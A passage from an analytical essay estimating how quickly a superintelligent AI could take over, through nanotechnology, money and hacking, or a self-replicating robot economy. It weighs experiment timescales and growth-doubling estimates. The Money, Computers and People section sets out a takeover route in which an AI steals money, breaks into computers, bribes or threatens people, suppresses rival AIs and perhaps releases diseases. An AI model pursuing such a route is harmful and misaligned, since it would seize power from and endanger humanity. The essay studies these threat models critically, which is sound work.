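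Protein design is much more advanced. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. Quinton Dowling and colleagues designed proteins that assembled themselves into hollow cages of up to 960 parts, nearly a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Later that year Samuel King and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 worked.

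These results make the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario more believable than the second. AI can already help design proteins that assemble into useful structures, and the designs increasingly work without many rounds of correction. But a virus relies on a living cell to copy it, and a protein cage can't build anything. Nobody has shown how to get from proteins to diamond-like machines. titotal asks how a floppy biological machine could keep the tool it holds from sticking to other tools, when a precise laboratory instrument has trouble doing so.

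### Designing a machine without long experiment

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. In his 2008 essay "That Alien Message", he imagined one that watched a falling apple on a webcam and had thought of general relativity by the third frame. Molecules seem well suited to this sort of reasoning, because physicists already know the equations that govern them.

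Solving those equations exactly is impractical for anything larger than a very small molecule, so chemists use approximations. These can go wrong when two outcomes are almost equally likely. In Blue and colleagues' experiment, a pair of carbon atoms sat between the tool and the silicon surface, and either of its two bonds might break when they pulled the tool away. The calculated bond strengths were 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts. The difference of 0.03 is smaller than the error of about 0.04 that quantum chemists usually consider excellent. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, slightly more than half.

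titotal describes a similar problem with an older tool designed for diamond. In one simulation the tool failed to leave its carbon atoms behind four times out of five. Later researchers used a more advanced simulation and found that it worked every time. Only an experiment could show which was right, and Moriarty's team could not get clear enough images of diamond to do one.

However, Blue and colleagues' next result supports Yudkowsky's view. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which they expected to strengthen the weak bond and make the tool pull silicon atoms out of the surface. It did so in all 163 attempts. Good designers can choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, and a superintelligence might do this throughout a whole machine. It could also learn shortcuts that avoid solving the equations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes,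 works this way, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that people had measured over decades. No comparable collection exists for machines that place atoms.

The number of rounds of experiments matters more than how quickly the AI thinks. If a laboratory delivers an order in 72 hours, as Yudkowsky assumed, and testing takes another day, each round takes four days.

| Rounds of experiment, each depending on the last | Time |
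|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days |
| 10 | 40 days |
| 100 | 13 months |

Running a thousand experiments at once helps only if the AI can choose them all in advance. To finish within days, it would have to get nearly every stage right on the first attempt, including the step from proteins to harder materials.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that the outside world limits the speed of innovation, because people learn much of what makes a technology work by using it in real conditions. In one of their examples, self-driving car companies had to expand their tests gradually over many years because mistakes on the road can kill people. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also accept that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for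 special materials and regulation all take time.

An AI trying to seize power could ignore regulators and tolerate accidents, so part of this argument doesn't apply to it. It would still have to wait for deliveries and for chemical reactions to finish.

Kokotajlo debated this with titotal in the comments on the investigation. Both were at least about 95 per cent confident that some replicator more impressive than bacteria was physically possible. Kokotajlo guessed a 50 per cent chance that a million superintelligences, with an obedient nation to work for them, could invent powerful nanotechnology within a few years, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would be diamond-like. titotal expected experiments to slow them down, since laboratory workers act at human speed and a fully automated laboratory would itself probably take years to build. Kokotajlo thought building one might take less than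 a year.

Neither of them defended a timescale of days. Their disagreement suggests that nanotechnology is a plausible route to power within a few years of superintelligence, and perhaps within months. A timescale of days is plausible only if the AI can skip almost all the experiments that human researchers have needed, and the history of chemistry gives little reason to expect that.

### Money, computers and people

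An AI might not need new machines to take control. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could earn or steal a huge amount of money and break into nearly every computer system in the world within days or weeks. It could then run copies of itself in many countries and get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. He expects it to use this influence to stop anyone from building a rival AI, and possibly to release new diseases.

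This route offers the strongest case for a takeover within weeks. Money and software move almost instantly, and the AI could use people to do physical work instead of inventing machines to do it. But it would face banks that can freeze accounts and security teams with their own powerful AI. A failed attack would also warn everybody. A critic of Byrnes argued that this makes attacks much harder than they seem, because an AI that gets caught may not get a second attempt.

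Byrnes compared the AI to Joseph Stalin, who became dictator of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence. The example shows that one mind can gain control of a great country, but not that it can do so quickly. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922 and took until the end of the decade to defeat his rivals. Unlike Stalin, an AI could negotiate with thousands of people at once, but it would still have to wait for them to decide and act.

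Control through people also leaves the AI dependent on them. The critic pointed out that electricity grids would fail within days or weeks if their workers disappeared, and that most computers would stop soon afterwards. Byrnes replied with an extreme case in which everyone on Earth dies and a single AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann survives, with one chip, a solar panel and two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips can last decades, so the robots would have plenty of time to salvage more of both from empty houses and data centres.

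The critic agreed that such an AI, with its own solar power, could eventually rebuild industry, though very slowly. An AI could therefore survive without a working economy, but it would have very little power to fight anyone while it rebuilt. It would be safer for the AI to keep human workers until it could replace them. Taking control of people could plausibly take weeks or months, but becoming independent of them would probably take years without nanotechnology.

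### Robots that build robots

Robots are the more ordinary way to replace human workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), they expect it to start with AI directing human workers, for example by monitoring their work through phones and giving advice. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, and that better management could triple the output of firms. If office workers who had lost their jobs also doubled the manual workforce, physical output would rise about tenfold within a few years. A commenter doubted that the manual workforce could double, because most of the world's workers already do manual jobs.

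Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. A single robot would probably not copy itself. Hanson argued in "Dreams of Autarky", an essay he reposted during the 2008 debate, that people who think about the future expect far too much self-sufficiency, even though modern production depends on trade between many specialists. Davidson and Hadshar largely avoid this objection, because their replicator is a whole network of mines, power stations and factories.

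They estimated its doubling time in two ways. Each year, American manufacturers produce value equal to about half that of their buildings and equipment, so they could in principle replace it all in two years. Running day and night under better management might cut this to one year. The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but building the new factories raises the doubling time to about a year.

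Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar answer with much more detailed data. The US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. Binder used these records to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output was reinvested. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. The result doesn't assume any new technology, and it hardly changes if the robots and chips are ten times as expensive.

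But the economy doesn't start with enough robots. If human-level AI arrived today, Binder expects total output would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would take about four. This is far too slow for the hours or weeks in Yudkowsky's claim, since one company would have to double in size every 15 hours to match the world economy in a week.

Growth would speed up as companies learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the time until robots double in less than a week is then:

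| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time until robots double in under a week | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | about 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | about a billionfold |

In the last case, shortages of land, materials or energy might stop the growth first. Davidson and Hadshar still expect very small machines to eventually double in days or weeks. They base this on animals with brains, such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

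Readers of *The industrial explosion* disagreed about whether its projected growth was too fast or too slow. One pointed out that a factory powered by solar panels must first collect enough energy to make the next set of panels, which could limit how quickly it doubles. Another replied that this limit applies only to present technology, because duckweed, a small floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double within a day or two. Others asked why a superintelligence would bother with large robots if it could develop nanotechnology in one laboratory within days.

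The answer depends on how much physical experience an AI needs before it can design better machines. Ajeya Cotra contrasts two views on her blog Planned Obsolescence. On the fast view, software alone produces a vastly superhuman AI within months, and that AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI progress can keep accelerating only once robots have automated chip production and everything else AI depends on, so the same change takes years and people outside the AI companies can see it coming. Even on the slow view, a country that started two years before its rivals could have four times their industrial output if production doubled every year.
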